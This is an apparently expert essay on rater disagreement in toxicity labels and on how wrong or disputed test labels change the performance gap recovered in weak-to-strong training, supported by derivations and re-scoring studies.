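*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each comment.

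Raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of the comments, but this figure overstates how divided they were. On a five-point scale, one rater choosing "slightly toxic" while four choose "not at all toxic" counts as disagreement. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately included many disputed comments. Half of the comments had Perspective API scores between 0.5 and 0.8, a range in which raters in a pilot study had agreed only 65% to 68% of the time. The median variance was 0.8, which results when four raters agree and the fifth is two points away. Only 7.5% of comments produced what Kumar and colleagues call widespread disagreement.

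They then estimated how each trait changes the odds that a rater will call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. The last column below converts each odds ratio to a percentage, assuming the comparison group called 20% of comments toxic.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 32% |
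| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 24% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 20% |
| Female | Male | 0.95 (not significant) | 19% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 16% |

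Personal experience matters about as much as most demographic traits here, but participants reported it after rating the comments, and the rating may have affected what they reported.

The tiny difference between conservatives and liberals is an average over all kinds of comments, which can hide opposite effects. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies that separated anti-Black language, AAE and vulgarity. Annotators who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic. In a dataset with both kinds of post, these differences could cancel out in the average while still changing many individual labels. The findings also suggest that the dialect bias found by Sap and colleagues depends partly on which raters a project recruits.

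### Ratings by people from the groups mentioned

Goyal and colleagues tested whether members of a group judge comments about that group differently. They recruited three pools of raters aged 18 to 35 in the United States: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who belonged to neither group. All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, of which one third mentioned Black people, one third mentioned LGBTQ people and one third mentioned neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool, for a total of 382,500 ratings.

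On average, the pools' ratings differed very little. The odds that the control pool would rate a comment as toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19% toxic. The difference between the control and African American pools was not statistically significant. The control pool differed more from the other two in rating threats, with odds ratios of 0.820 against the LGBTQ pool and 0.714 against the African American pool.

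These results do not fit well with Kumar and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.64 for LGBTQ+ raters. I suspect training explains some of the difference. Goyal and colleagues' raters took a screening test that explained any wrong answers, and the recruiting company chose those with the highest scores, whereas Kumar and colleagues asked participants what "toxic" meant to them. A shared definition could reduce differences between groups. But the studies also used comments from different sites and raters of different ages, so neither estimate is a safe guide to other datasets.

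The rater pools in Goyal and colleagues' study differed little on average but sometimes differed widely on individual comments. On a four-point scale, the average ratings of the control pool and each of the other pools differed by at least one point on about 12% of comments. The control pool rated some of these comments as more toxic and others as less toxic. Four of five control raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, while no LGBTQ rater did. Every LGBTQ rater objected to a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and no control rater did.

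Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences. With only five raters per pool, some large differences will occur by chance. If half of all potential raters in every pool would call a comment "toxic" and half "not toxic", two pools of five would differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Most comments are less contested, so chance probably does not explain the whole 12%, but it could explain a good part of it.

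Large differences were only slightly more common on comments that mention identity than on other comments. Goyal and colleagues report that 71% of the comments with large differences mention identity, compared with about half of those with no difference, but two thirds of all the comments in the study mention one of the two groups by design. Large differences therefore occurred on about 13% of comments that mention identity and 11% of those that do not.

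The study also gives little evidence that ordinary raters generally treat mentions of gay people as toxic. If they did, LGBTQ raters should have rated fewer comments toxic than ordinary raters, but they rated slightly more. This evidence is indirect because two thirds of the comments were not selected for mentioning LGBTQ people. Still, the evidence for identity-term bias is stronger for models than for the human labels they are trained on.

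### How much do groups explain?

Dutta and colleagues reanalysed the same ratings to compare agreement within and between rater pools. Within pools, chance-corrected agreement on toxicity was 0.268 for LGBTQ raters, 0.240 for the control pool and 0.202 for African American raters. Between pools, it ranged from 0.184 to 0.207. Two people from the same group therefore disagree nearly as much as two people from different groups. Most of the disagreement comes from individual differences and rater error.

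Merged labels need a different comparison, because averaging many ratings removes individual quirks but keeps whatever the group has in common. Dutta and colleagues also divide agreement between two pools by the typical agreement within them. A result of 1 would mean that crossing from one group to another makes no difference. For the control and African American pools, it is

$$\frac{0.184}{\sqrt{0.240 \times 0.202}} \approx 0.84$$

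and the other two pairs come to 0.82 and 0.80. This works much like the standard correction for unreliable measurements, so the figures indicate roughly how closely the groups' average ratings would match if each comment had a great many raters. By that measure, the groups largely share a view of which comments are toxic, but even a very large panel from one group would not exactly reproduce the other group's labels.

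Replacing the dataset's raters made a bigger difference. The same measure was only 0.57 to 0.66 when Dutta and colleagues compared the original Civil Comments ratings with those from the newer pools. The two sets of ratings differ in date, recruitment and screening, any of which could explain the result. Researchers studying how far toxicity labels depend on the rater should pay at least as much attention to how a project recruits and trains raters as to their demographics.

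Kumar and colleagues also conclude that individual differences matter more than group differences, but their main evidence makes the gap look larger than it is. They used Perspective API scores to predict which comments each participant would not want to see. A single cut-off for everyone was right 37% of the time. Separate cut-offs for demographic groups raised accuracy to at most 44% (for age groups), while personal cut-offs raised it to 68%, a relative improvement of 86% over the single cut-off.

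That improvement is measured against a very poor baseline. Participants did not want to see 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic, and presumably a smaller share of the others, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right more than 60% of the time. The shared cut-off did so badly because Kumar and colleagues chose it to maximize the F1 score, which doesn't count acceptable comments correctly left alone. They also appear to have chosen each personal cut-off using the same few comments they tested it on. Dutta and colleagues' comparison between pools is more convincing.

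### Whose judgments automated labels match

An automated labeller can also favour one group's view. For most of the disputed examples that Goyal and colleagues present, Perspective API's scores were closer to the control pool's ratings than to those of the African American or LGBTQ raters. The examples are few and not a random sample. *Annotators with Attitudes* likewise concludes from a case study of a popular toxicity detector that its scores reflect only particular beliefs and perspectives.

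Neither result shows that today's language models favour the same groups when they label data. Goyal and colleagues have published all their ratings, so anyone labelling data with a language model can check which pool it matches best. The check needs to include comments the pools disagree on, since a model can match every pool well on the easy ones.

### Patterns a model can learn

A model trained on text and merged labels has no information about who rated each comment. If a contested comment's label depends on which four people rated it, the model cannot predict that label, even if all four hold firm views. But when most raters share a tendency, such as rating AAE as offensive, the tendency shows up in the labels of thousands of comments with similar wording. Using more raters makes those labels reflect the shared tendency more consistently, so it is easier to learn.

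Models can exaggerate such tendencies. A classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the smaller Twitter collection classified as offensive 46% of the AAE tweets that the original crowd workers had labeled inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English.

A strong model can learn a bias like this from reference labels or from a weak supervisor's predictions, whereas random errors contain no pattern to learn. Copying the bias raises the model's score if the test labels share it, and lowers the score if only the weak supervisor has it, as in Dixon and colleagues' account of identity terms.

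## Theory: what wrong or disputed test labels do to the recovered gap

The effect of a wrong test label on PGR depends on which models benefit from it. A tired rater's mistake is as likely to affect the scoring of one model's answers as another's. A habit most raters share, such as marking a dialect as offensive, favours whichever model has learned it. The four derivations below build on this difference. They cover only models that have finished training, although errors in training labels matter too. They use invented scores and assume the test sets are large enough to ignore sampling error.

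### Derivation 1: random errors shrink the gap and leave PGR unchanged

Suppose raters give the wrong label to a share $e$ of test items, at random. A model with true accuracy $a$ now scores a point in two situations: when its answer and the label are both right, and when both are wrong. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers always match. The observed accuracy is therefore

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)a$$

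Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, prove the same relation for error rates. With $e = 0.15$, the three scores change like this:

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 15% random errors | 0.64 | 0.682 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

All three scores fall and the gap shrinks by 30%, but PGR stays the same. Subtracting one score from another removes the constant $e$, and the factor $1-2e$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. PGR is undefined only at $e = 0.5$, where the labels are random and the gap is zero. Below that, the smaller gap makes PGR noisier but doesn't bias it.

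Raters rarely err equally often in both directions, though. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, cover the case where raters miss toxic comments at one rate and wrongly flag harmless ones at another. Let $\alpha$ be the share of "toxic" labels that are wrong and $\beta$ the share of "not toxic" labels that are wrong. Then

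$$\text{observed} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{true} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

This also holds for ROC AUC and *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on toxic items and its accuracy on non-toxic ones. For both metrics, the measured score is again a linear function of the true score, so PGR doesn't change.

For example, suppose 8% of comments are toxic, and raters miss 20% of those and flag 2% of the harmless ones. Because harmless comments are so common, 22% of the "toxic" labels are wrong, along with about 1.7% of the "not toxic" labels. True AUCs of 0.85 for the weak model, 0.91 for the weak-to-strong model and 0.95 for the strong ceiling would be measured as 0.766, 0.811 and 0.842. The ceiling looks mediocre on these labels, but PGR is 0.6 with either set of AUCs.

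Plain accuracy has no such protection. Take a test set that is half toxic, with raters who miss 30% of the toxic comments and never flag a harmless one. The weak supervisor errs on 30% of both toxic and harmless comments. The student errs on 28% of the toxic comments and 20% of the harmless ones, and the ceiling errs on 20% of both. The true accuracies are again 0.70, 0.76 and 0.80, but the observed ones are 0.64, 0.694 and 0.71, so PGR rises from 0.60 to 0.77. The faulty labels overstate the student's recovery because it made most of its progress on harmless comments, where the labels are reliable. Balanced accuracy, computed on the same labels, still gives 0.60. Menon and colleagues prove that among all weighted sums of the two kinds of error, only the balanced one has this property. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) draws the same contrast between balanced error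 and plain misclassification.

Weak-to-strong studies use the safer measures. EleutherAI reports AUC, and Burns and colleagues use balanced test sets, on which plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy. If PGR is 60% on science questions and 20% on toxicity, errors in the toxicity test labels are therefore a poor explanation for the difference, provided that the errors are equally likely on every comment of the same class.

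### Derivation 2: contested items count for less

That condition usually doesn't hold. For now, the correct label means the one most potential raters would choose. A panel of five will almost always label a plain insult correctly, but it will mislabel 32% of the comments that 40% of people would call toxic.

If an item's label is wrong with probability $e(x)$, a model that answers the item correctly scores $1-e(x)$ points on average, and a model that answers incorrectly scores $e(x)$. Only the difference, $1-2e(x)$, affects comparisons between models, so it acts as the item's weight, as Manwani and Sastry show in their general formula. The weight is 1 when the label is certain to be correct and 0 when it is equally likely to be right or wrong.

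Here is an example with two kinds of comment:

| | Share of test set | Gap between weak supervisor and ceiling | Part of the gap recovered | Label error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear comments | 60% | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 | 1 |
| Contested comments | 40% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With correct labels,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.045 + 0.4 \times 0.08}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.059}{0.110} \approx 0.54$$

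With the faulty labels, the contested comments count for only 0.4 of their proper share:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.027 + 0.4 \times 0.032}{0.030 + 0.4 \times 0.080} = \frac{0.0398}{0.0620} \approx 0.64$$

The student recovered 90% of the gap on clear comments and 40% on contested ones, and the faulty labels pulled the overall figure towards 90%. So random error can make weak-to-strong training look better than it is. It can also make the training look worse. If the student had recovered 40% of the gap on clear comments and 80% on contested ones, the true PGR would be 0.69 and the observed PGR would be 0.61.

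If the ceiling beats the supervisor on both clear and contested comments and no weight is negative, the observed PGR must lie between the PGRs for the two kinds of comment. Random error can therefore make recovery look too low only if the student recovers a larger share of the gap on contested comments than on clear ones. That seems the less likely pattern, because a weak supervisor's labels are probably worst on contested comments. This is a guess, but a study could check it by reporting PGR separately for clear and contested comments.

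Uneven label error rates can also change which of two models looks better. Manwani and Sastry give an example with 16 data points, on which one classifier makes two mistakes and another makes four. Three of the second classifier's mistakes fall on points with a 40% label error rate, so each counts as a fifth of a mistake. The second classifier then scores better by about one percentage point, even though it is worse. In the same way, a student that truly beats its supervisor could get a negative PGR.

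AUC is more robust here, but not fully. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that under a broad class of item-dependent errors, the best possible ranking of the items stays the best. A perfect model would therefore still have the highest AUC, but the proof does not guarantee that the relative distances between three imperfect models stay the same, and PGR is calculated from those distances.

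The weights also depend on how many people rated each comment. For a comment that 40% of people would call toxic, the weight is 0.37 with five raters and above 0.84 with 60. With four raters, as in most of Civil Comments, the weight is slightly below zero because ties count as toxic, so a model that sides with the majority of people scores lower on average than one that sides with the minority.

Balancing the test set makes this much worse. If 8% of a dataset's comments are labelled toxic and an experimenter draws equal numbers from each label, each comment labelled toxic is 11.5 times as likely to be drawn as one labelled non-toxic. Among comments that 40% of people would call toxic, rated by panels of five, 32% are labelled toxic in the full dataset, compared with 84% in the balanced test set.

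Menon and colleagues state that, in general, the classifier with the best balanced accuracy flags every item whose chance of a toxic label exceeds the overall rate of toxic labels, which is 8% here. A balanced test therefore measures how well a classifier identifies comments that are more likely than average to be labelled toxic. This is reasonable to measure, but it differs from identifying comments that most readers would object to. AUC avoids the problem because it uses no cut-off.

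Scoring models against the share of raters who objected removes the problem of uneven weights altogether. Suppose a model predicts 0.6 for a comment, and the score is the squared difference between 0.6 and the panel's share. If the panel is a random draw of $m$ raters from a population in which a share $p$ objects, then on average

$$(\text{prediction} - \text{panel share})^2 = (\text{prediction} - p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

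The last term is larger for contested comments and small panels, but it is the same for all three models, so subtracting one score from another cancels it. PGR would therefore be the same with four raters per comment as with 4,000.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines PGR in a closely related way in its theory of weak-to-strong training. It measures each model's squared distance from a noise-free target, so noise in test labels does not affect the result. Empirical studies rarely score models this way, although Civil Comments would allow it because it records the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. Squared error does not correct for a bias that the raters share, however, because adding more raters would not remove that bias from the fraction.

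### Derivation 3: learned errors can hide recovery or create it

Now suppose that 10% of the test labels are wrong in a pattern that a model can learn, such as harmless dialect marked as offensive. The ceiling model was trained on reference labels with the same pattern, so it reproduces 80% of the wrong labels. The student and the weak supervisor each reproduce 50%. On the 90% of items with correct labels, accuracy is 0.82 for the ceiling, 0.80 for the student and 0.70 for the supervisor.

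| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test labels | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.818 | 0.65 |
| Corrected test labels | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.758 | 1.15 |

Examples with wrong labels contributed 0.08 to the ceiling's original score, because the ceiling matched most of those labels. Correcting the labels reduces that contribution to 0.02, and the ceiling's score falls below the student's. The student's score happens to stay the same, because the student matched exactly half of the wrong labels.

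A PGR of 1.15 is not a fair figure either, because the strong ceiling is supposed to represent the best the large model can do, and this one learned from bad labels. If a fresh copy of the large model trained on corrected labels scored 0.82 on everything, PGR would be 0.09 / 0.14 = 0.64, almost the same as the original figure. Correcting the test labels without retraining the ceiling would therefore exaggerate recovery here.

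The general rule needs only the share $d$ of labels that are wrong and the share $m$ of those that each model reproduces:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{corrected gap} + 2d\,(m_{\text{ceiling}} - m_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{observed gain} = \text{corrected gain} + 2d\,(m_{\text{student}} - m_{\text{weak}})$$

Here the gain is the student's score minus the weak supervisor's, so PGR is the gain divided by the gap. The effect of wrong labels on PGR depends on how much more often one model reproduces them than another. The next table keeps the same accuracies on correctly labelled items and varies only how often the weak supervisor and the student reproduce the wrong labels. The ceiling's rate stays at 80%.

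| Weak supervisor reproduces | Student reproduces | Observed PGR | PGR with corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.56 | 1.11 |

In the second row, the student has more of the bias than its supervisor. Its true accuracy is lower than in the first row, but its observed PGR rises from 0.65 to 0.87. A student could acquire this extra bias by exaggerating a mild tendency in its training labels, as Sap and colleagues' classifier did with African American English.

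When all three models share the bias equally, it doesn't change PGR, so readers can't tell from PGR that the models are wrong about the same comments. Equal rates of bias are a natural starting assumption for toxicity data because both the supervisor and the ceiling learn from the dataset's reference labels.

The last row describes what researchers hope weak-to-strong training will achieve: the student learns the intended concept despite the supervisor's bias. Under the original labels, this counts as failure, and PGR drops to 0.56.

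A modest systematic error in the test labels can make a good result look bad. The true scores used earlier, 0.70 for the supervisor, 0.76 for the student and 0.80 for the ceiling, give a PGR of 0.6. If 10% of the test labels are wrong, and the supervisor and ceiling each reproduce 80% of those errors while the student reproduces 60%, the observed gain falls to 0.02, the observed gap stays at 0.10, and PGR falls to 0.2. The same drop requires a far larger distortion if the student and supervisor are equally biased and only the ceiling has learned more of the error. With 20% of labels wrong, the ceiling would have to reproduce the errors 50 percentage points more often than the supervisor, which would triple the observed gap to 0.30. A gap that large would at least look odd next to the gaps on other tasks.

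This arithmetic doesn't show whether real students drop their supervisors' biases. There is better evidence that stronger models absorb the errors in reference labels, which inflates the ceiling. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They flagged suspicious labels by comparing them with a model's predictions, then had five crowd workers check each flagged label (or a sample, for the largest datasets). On average, the workers confirmed that about half of the labels they checked were wrong. Across the ten test sets, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and the figure for one of them, a set of film reviews, was 2.9%.

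On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and they did worse on the corrected labels. Correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked on each full test set. But on ImageNet, the small ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

Northcutt and colleagues' method probably misses some of the errors that matter most for PGR. It flags a label only when a model predicts a different one, so it tends to miss errors that the model has fully learned. Their case studies also use image classifiers and mostly uncontroversial categories. Wrong labels would be even harder to find in toxicity data, where workers may share the bias they are checking for.

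### Derivation 4: disagreement limits the best possible score

If 70% of raters call a comment toxic, a model that answers "toxic" will match one randomly chosen rater 70% of the time. No model can do better, however capable it is. For a whole test set, the highest possible expected accuracy is the average over items of

$$\max(p, 1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who would call the item toxic. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use the same fact the other way round: the lowest possible error rate, known as the *Bayes error*, is the average of the smaller share. Slips and sincere differences of opinion lower the limit equally, since both move $p$ away from 0 or 1.

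The limit rises if the test label is the majority vote of a panel. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) gives the general formula for how voting reduces label error. For panels with an odd number of raters, the best possible accuracy on a single comment is:

| Share who call it toxic | One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Nine raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
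| 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Nine raters settle a 90–10 split almost completely but still get a 60–40 split wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Agreement figures are enough to put rough bounds on the limit. On an item with share $p$, two random raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If they agree on a share $A$ of all items, the best possible accuracy against one rater lies between $A$ and

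$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

The lower bound applies if every item is either unanimous or an even split, and the upper bound if every item is equally contested. Where the two answers are about equally common, the agreement found was 63% to 77%. Agreement of 63% puts the limit between 63% and 75%, and agreement of 77% puts it between 77% and 87%. A perfect model might therefore score only about 70% on data such as Anthropic's comparisons, each of which records one person's choice. This estimate is loose because the 63% may come from an unusually hard sample.

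A low limit does not imply a low PGR. If every item were equally contested, the limit would compress all three scores as in Derivation 1, and PGR would not move. What matters is that contested and clear items mix, and that voting changes their relative weights. In the example under Derivation 2, the contested comments had an error rate of 0.3, which is what a single rater produces when 70% of people agree. With larger panels, the same three models would get these results:

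| Raters per comment | Weight of contested comments | Observed PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Two studies could train identical models on identical comments and report different recovery only because one of them paid for more raters.

The limit is hard to estimate from real ratings because nobody observes $p$ directly. The obvious substitute is the corresponding share among the few people who rated the comment. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that, on average, this substitute never overstates the lowest possible error and usually understates it. Small panels are unanimous too often. If a comment splits people evenly, four raters will all agree one time in eight and divide three to one half of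 the time. On average, the smaller side has 31% of the votes, so the best possible accuracy appears to be 69% when it is actually 50%.

Adding raters shrinks the understatement quickly if most items are clear, but slowly if many are near an even split. For a set of everyday images with about 50 raters each, Ushio and colleagues put an upper bound of 0.3 percentage points on it. Toxicity data are much less favourable because they have more borderline items and often only four raters per item.

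They also warn against borrowing ratings from another source. The makers of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, searched for pictures of each category and then shrank them. Later researchers showed raters the shrunken versions, which made the task harder than the one that produced the original labels. Plugging the later ratings into Ishida and colleagues' formula therefore gives a "lowest possible" error that is higher than an existing model's actual error. Using the newer Civil Comments ratings to estimate the limit on the original labels would be a similar mistake, because Dutta and colleagues found that the two match poorly.

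A model's probabilities are not a safe substitute either, even if they are well calibrated (meaning that about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are labelled toxic). A model that gives every comment a score of 0.08 is perfectly calibrated on data that are 8% toxic, but its scores can't be used to tell which comments people dispute.

Some datasets keep only the majority label, which makes the problem worse. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows that researchers can recover the raters' underlying probabilities from individual votes, but can recover them from majority labels only if they know how many people voted and how the chance of a vote depends on the item.

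### PGR depends on whose judgement counts

All four derivations compare the observed PGR with a true PGR. The true PGR has a clear meaning when the wrong labels are slips, because the rater would agree on reflection that the label was wrong. When raters genuinely disagree, someone must first decide whose judgment counts as correct.

The dialect example from Derivation 3 makes this concrete. Suppose the disputed 10% of labels are not mistakes. Most readers really do find those comments offensive, and speakers of the dialect really do not. The three models and their answers stay the same:

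| Who judges the disputed comments | PGR |
|---|---|
| The majority of readers | 0.65 |
| Speakers of the dialect | 1.15 |
| One person, equally likely to come from either group | 0.83 |

Any answer to a disputed comment has a 50% chance of matching such a judge, so those comments drop out of the third figure, which depends only on the other 90%. None of the three figures contains a measurement error. A researcher who reports 0.65 as the recovery rate is using the majority's standard, and changing it to 1.15 as a correction would mean using the speakers' standard instead.

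Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, analyse the same difficulty for language models that rate other models' outputs. They separate three sources of variation in human ratings: sincere differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing a rater to choose one answer when two seem reasonable. In their framework, the evaluator must specify the population of raters, and the cut-off for calling a comment toxic is a policy decision. They also prove that two ways of scoring systems are guaranteed to rank them all alike only if a better score on one always means a better score on the other.

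They had five language models rate comments from Civil Comments and compared the results with the human ratings. One measure was how often a model would make the same decision as the human raters about whether to suppress a comment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this measure, at 0.61, while Mistral Small scored 0.06. But Mistral Small did best when the models were scored by squared error against the full spread of human ratings.

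They then varied an assumption about what the human ratings mean. If 30% of the raters who chose "Not Toxic" or "Hard to Say" would also have accepted "Toxic" as reasonable, Mistral Small matches the human decisions 84% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 55%. Neither the models' answers nor the recorded ratings have changed. The 30% is hypothetical, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that no one can determine the real figure from the ratings alone, even if raters make no mistakes. The same problem affects all three scores used to compute PGR, those of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

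Their simulations also fit the first derivation. Even when raters made errors 30% of the time, the errors usually had less effect on which model looked best than forced choices did, because the simulated errors affected only the human ratings and were unrelated to the models' answers.

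## Re-scoring studies: how model performance changes when the reference labels change

The derivations above used invented scores. Several studies have measured the effect of changing the test labels, using real ratings and mostly real models. They keep a model's answers fixed and score them against individual raters' labels, corrected labels or the full distribution of ratings.

### Scoring a model against individual raters

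When six of ten raters call a comment toxic, scoring against the majority label gives a model full credit for agreeing with them and ignores the other four. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) includes the dissenting raters in the score, but counts only each rater's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same comment many times with no memory of earlier answers.

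They applied the method to Civil Comments, which contains 100,696 ratings from people who saw the same comment more than once:

1. They sorted comments into 20 bands by the share of raters who chose "toxic", and measured how often raters in each band contradicted their own earlier answer. In the band from 55% to 60%, the rate was 29.1%.
2. They turned this into a slip rate $f$. Two answers from one person differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability $2f(1-f)$. A rate of 29.1% therefore means that 17.6% of answers are slips.
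3. They removed the slips from the vote. Slips push every split towards 50–50, so an observed share $p$ corresponds to a stable share of $(p-f)/(1-2f)$. A 60–40 vote becomes about 65–35. If the minority is smaller than the slip rate, the method treats the comment as unanimous.
4. They drew ten labels per comment from the corrected split and compared the model's single answer with each of them.

They began with an imaginary classifier, the *oracle*, which always gives the majority answer. On ordinary test labels it is perfect. These are its scores against individual people, on five tasks:

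| Task | Measure | All individual ratings | Slips removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment toxicity | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| News credibility | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meaning of a word in context | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Objects in small images | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The study's best-known result, a drop in toxicity performance from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. The 0.95 is the AUC of the best published model on majority labels, and the 0.73 is the oracle's AUC on stable labels. Gordon and colleagues also re-scored one real model, a neural network based on a popular entry in Jigsaw's public competition. Its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, a similar drop.

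Precision, the share of the network's flags that the labels support, barely moved (0.527 to 0.514). Recall, the share of "toxic" labels that the network catches, fell from 0.827 to 0.499. Most of the decline therefore comes from raters who objected to comments that the network didn't flag. If most raters accepted a comment, flagging it would match the objectors' labels but contradict everyone else's. The lower score measures how often raters disagree, so that no single prediction can match all their labels.

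### How far to trust the 0.73

The result depends on the assumption that each rater has one stable answer per comment and departs from it at random, about equally often on all comments with similar votes. If a rater misunderstands the instructions in the same way every time, the method treats the resulting labels as the rater's opinion, so it doesn't remove systematic label error. It also treats a rater who is torn between two answers as holding one of them, although Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that such a person might accept either.

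They tested the method on 577 comments that at least one person had rated three or more times, using each person's most frequent answer as the truth. The correction brought the oracle's accuracy 27.4% closer to its value on those labels and its AUC 35.5% closer, leaving most of the error in both.

The number also depends on how slips are estimated. For datasets without repeat ratings, the researchers predict each person's answer from those of similar raters and count wrong predictions as slips. On Civil Comments, this raises the average slip rate from 12.2% to 16.3% and the oracle's AUC from 0.734 to 0.806. I trust the repeat ratings more, because the prediction method can also count firm but unusual opinions as slips.

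Slips explain less than half of the loss under either estimate. Scored against all individual ratings, the oracle's AUC falls 0.303 short of perfect. Removing slips restores 0.037 of that loss (12%) under one estimate and 0.109 (36%) under the other. The small relabelling exercise by Arhin and colleagues suggested that raters' own inconsistency accounts for about half of their disagreement. The two calculations use different measures and needn't match, but both indicate that much of the disagreement is stable.

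A classifier that gives graded scores can achieve a higher AUC than the oracle in Gordon and colleagues' paper, which answers only yes or no. So their claim that the oracle's scores are the highest any classifier could achieve holds for accuracy but not for AUC. Suppose four of ten raters object to one comment and none of ten objects to another. The oracle labels both harmless, so it can't rank them and its AUC is 0.5. A model that scores the first comment above the second has an AUC of 0.81. A good graded model could therefore beat the oracle's 0.734 on the same ratings, and weak-to-strong studies that report AUC do use graded scores.

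### Correcting labels that are wrong

Where a label is plainly wrong, replacing it raises fewer questions about whose view counts. Although the corrections by Northcutt and colleagues did not change how models ranked on the full test sets, they reordered 34 ImageNet models on the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a new label:

| Model | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
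|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |

If ResNet-18 were a weak supervisor and the much larger NASNet the ceiling, correcting the labels would change the gap between them on these images from 13 points to minus 16. The supervisor would then outscore the ceiling, so PGR would have no sensible meaning there. But these images make up only 2.9% of the test set, so the correction would narrow the gap on the whole set by less than one point.

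AlexNet doesn't fit the usual summary of the pattern, that small models beat large ones on corrected labels. Neither do two versions of SqueezeNet, a network designed to be tiny, which stayed near the bottom on both sets of labels. The way the images were chosen may also have helped some models, because a ResNet-50 flagged the suspicious labels and supplied the alternatives that workers voted on, which favours models that make similar predictions. ResNet-18 and one version of ResNet-50 came first and second, though another version of ResNet-50 came 28th. Northcutt and colleagues found the same trend on CIFAR-10, but with only 18 corrected images.

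The method also dropped items from the re-scoring when workers could not agree on a single label, which removed about half of the confirmed errors on ImageNet. Among the film reviews, which are closer to toxicity data, workers rejected 725 labels as wrong but reached a majority for the alternative on only 173. A toxicity test set corrected this way would lose many of its contested items, and that alone would make scores on the remaining items look better.

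### Choosing a different panel

A researcher can also estimate how a different group of people would have labelled the data, instead of correcting the existing labels. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues trained a model to predict how each rater in a toxicity dataset would judge a new comment. A moderator specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six men and six women from several ethnic groups. The system fills the seats with matching simulated raters and combines their predicted verdicts. According to *Who Decides?* (2022), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the system does this for 100 different juries of the same make-up and reports the median jury's behaviour, so one unusual juror has little influence.

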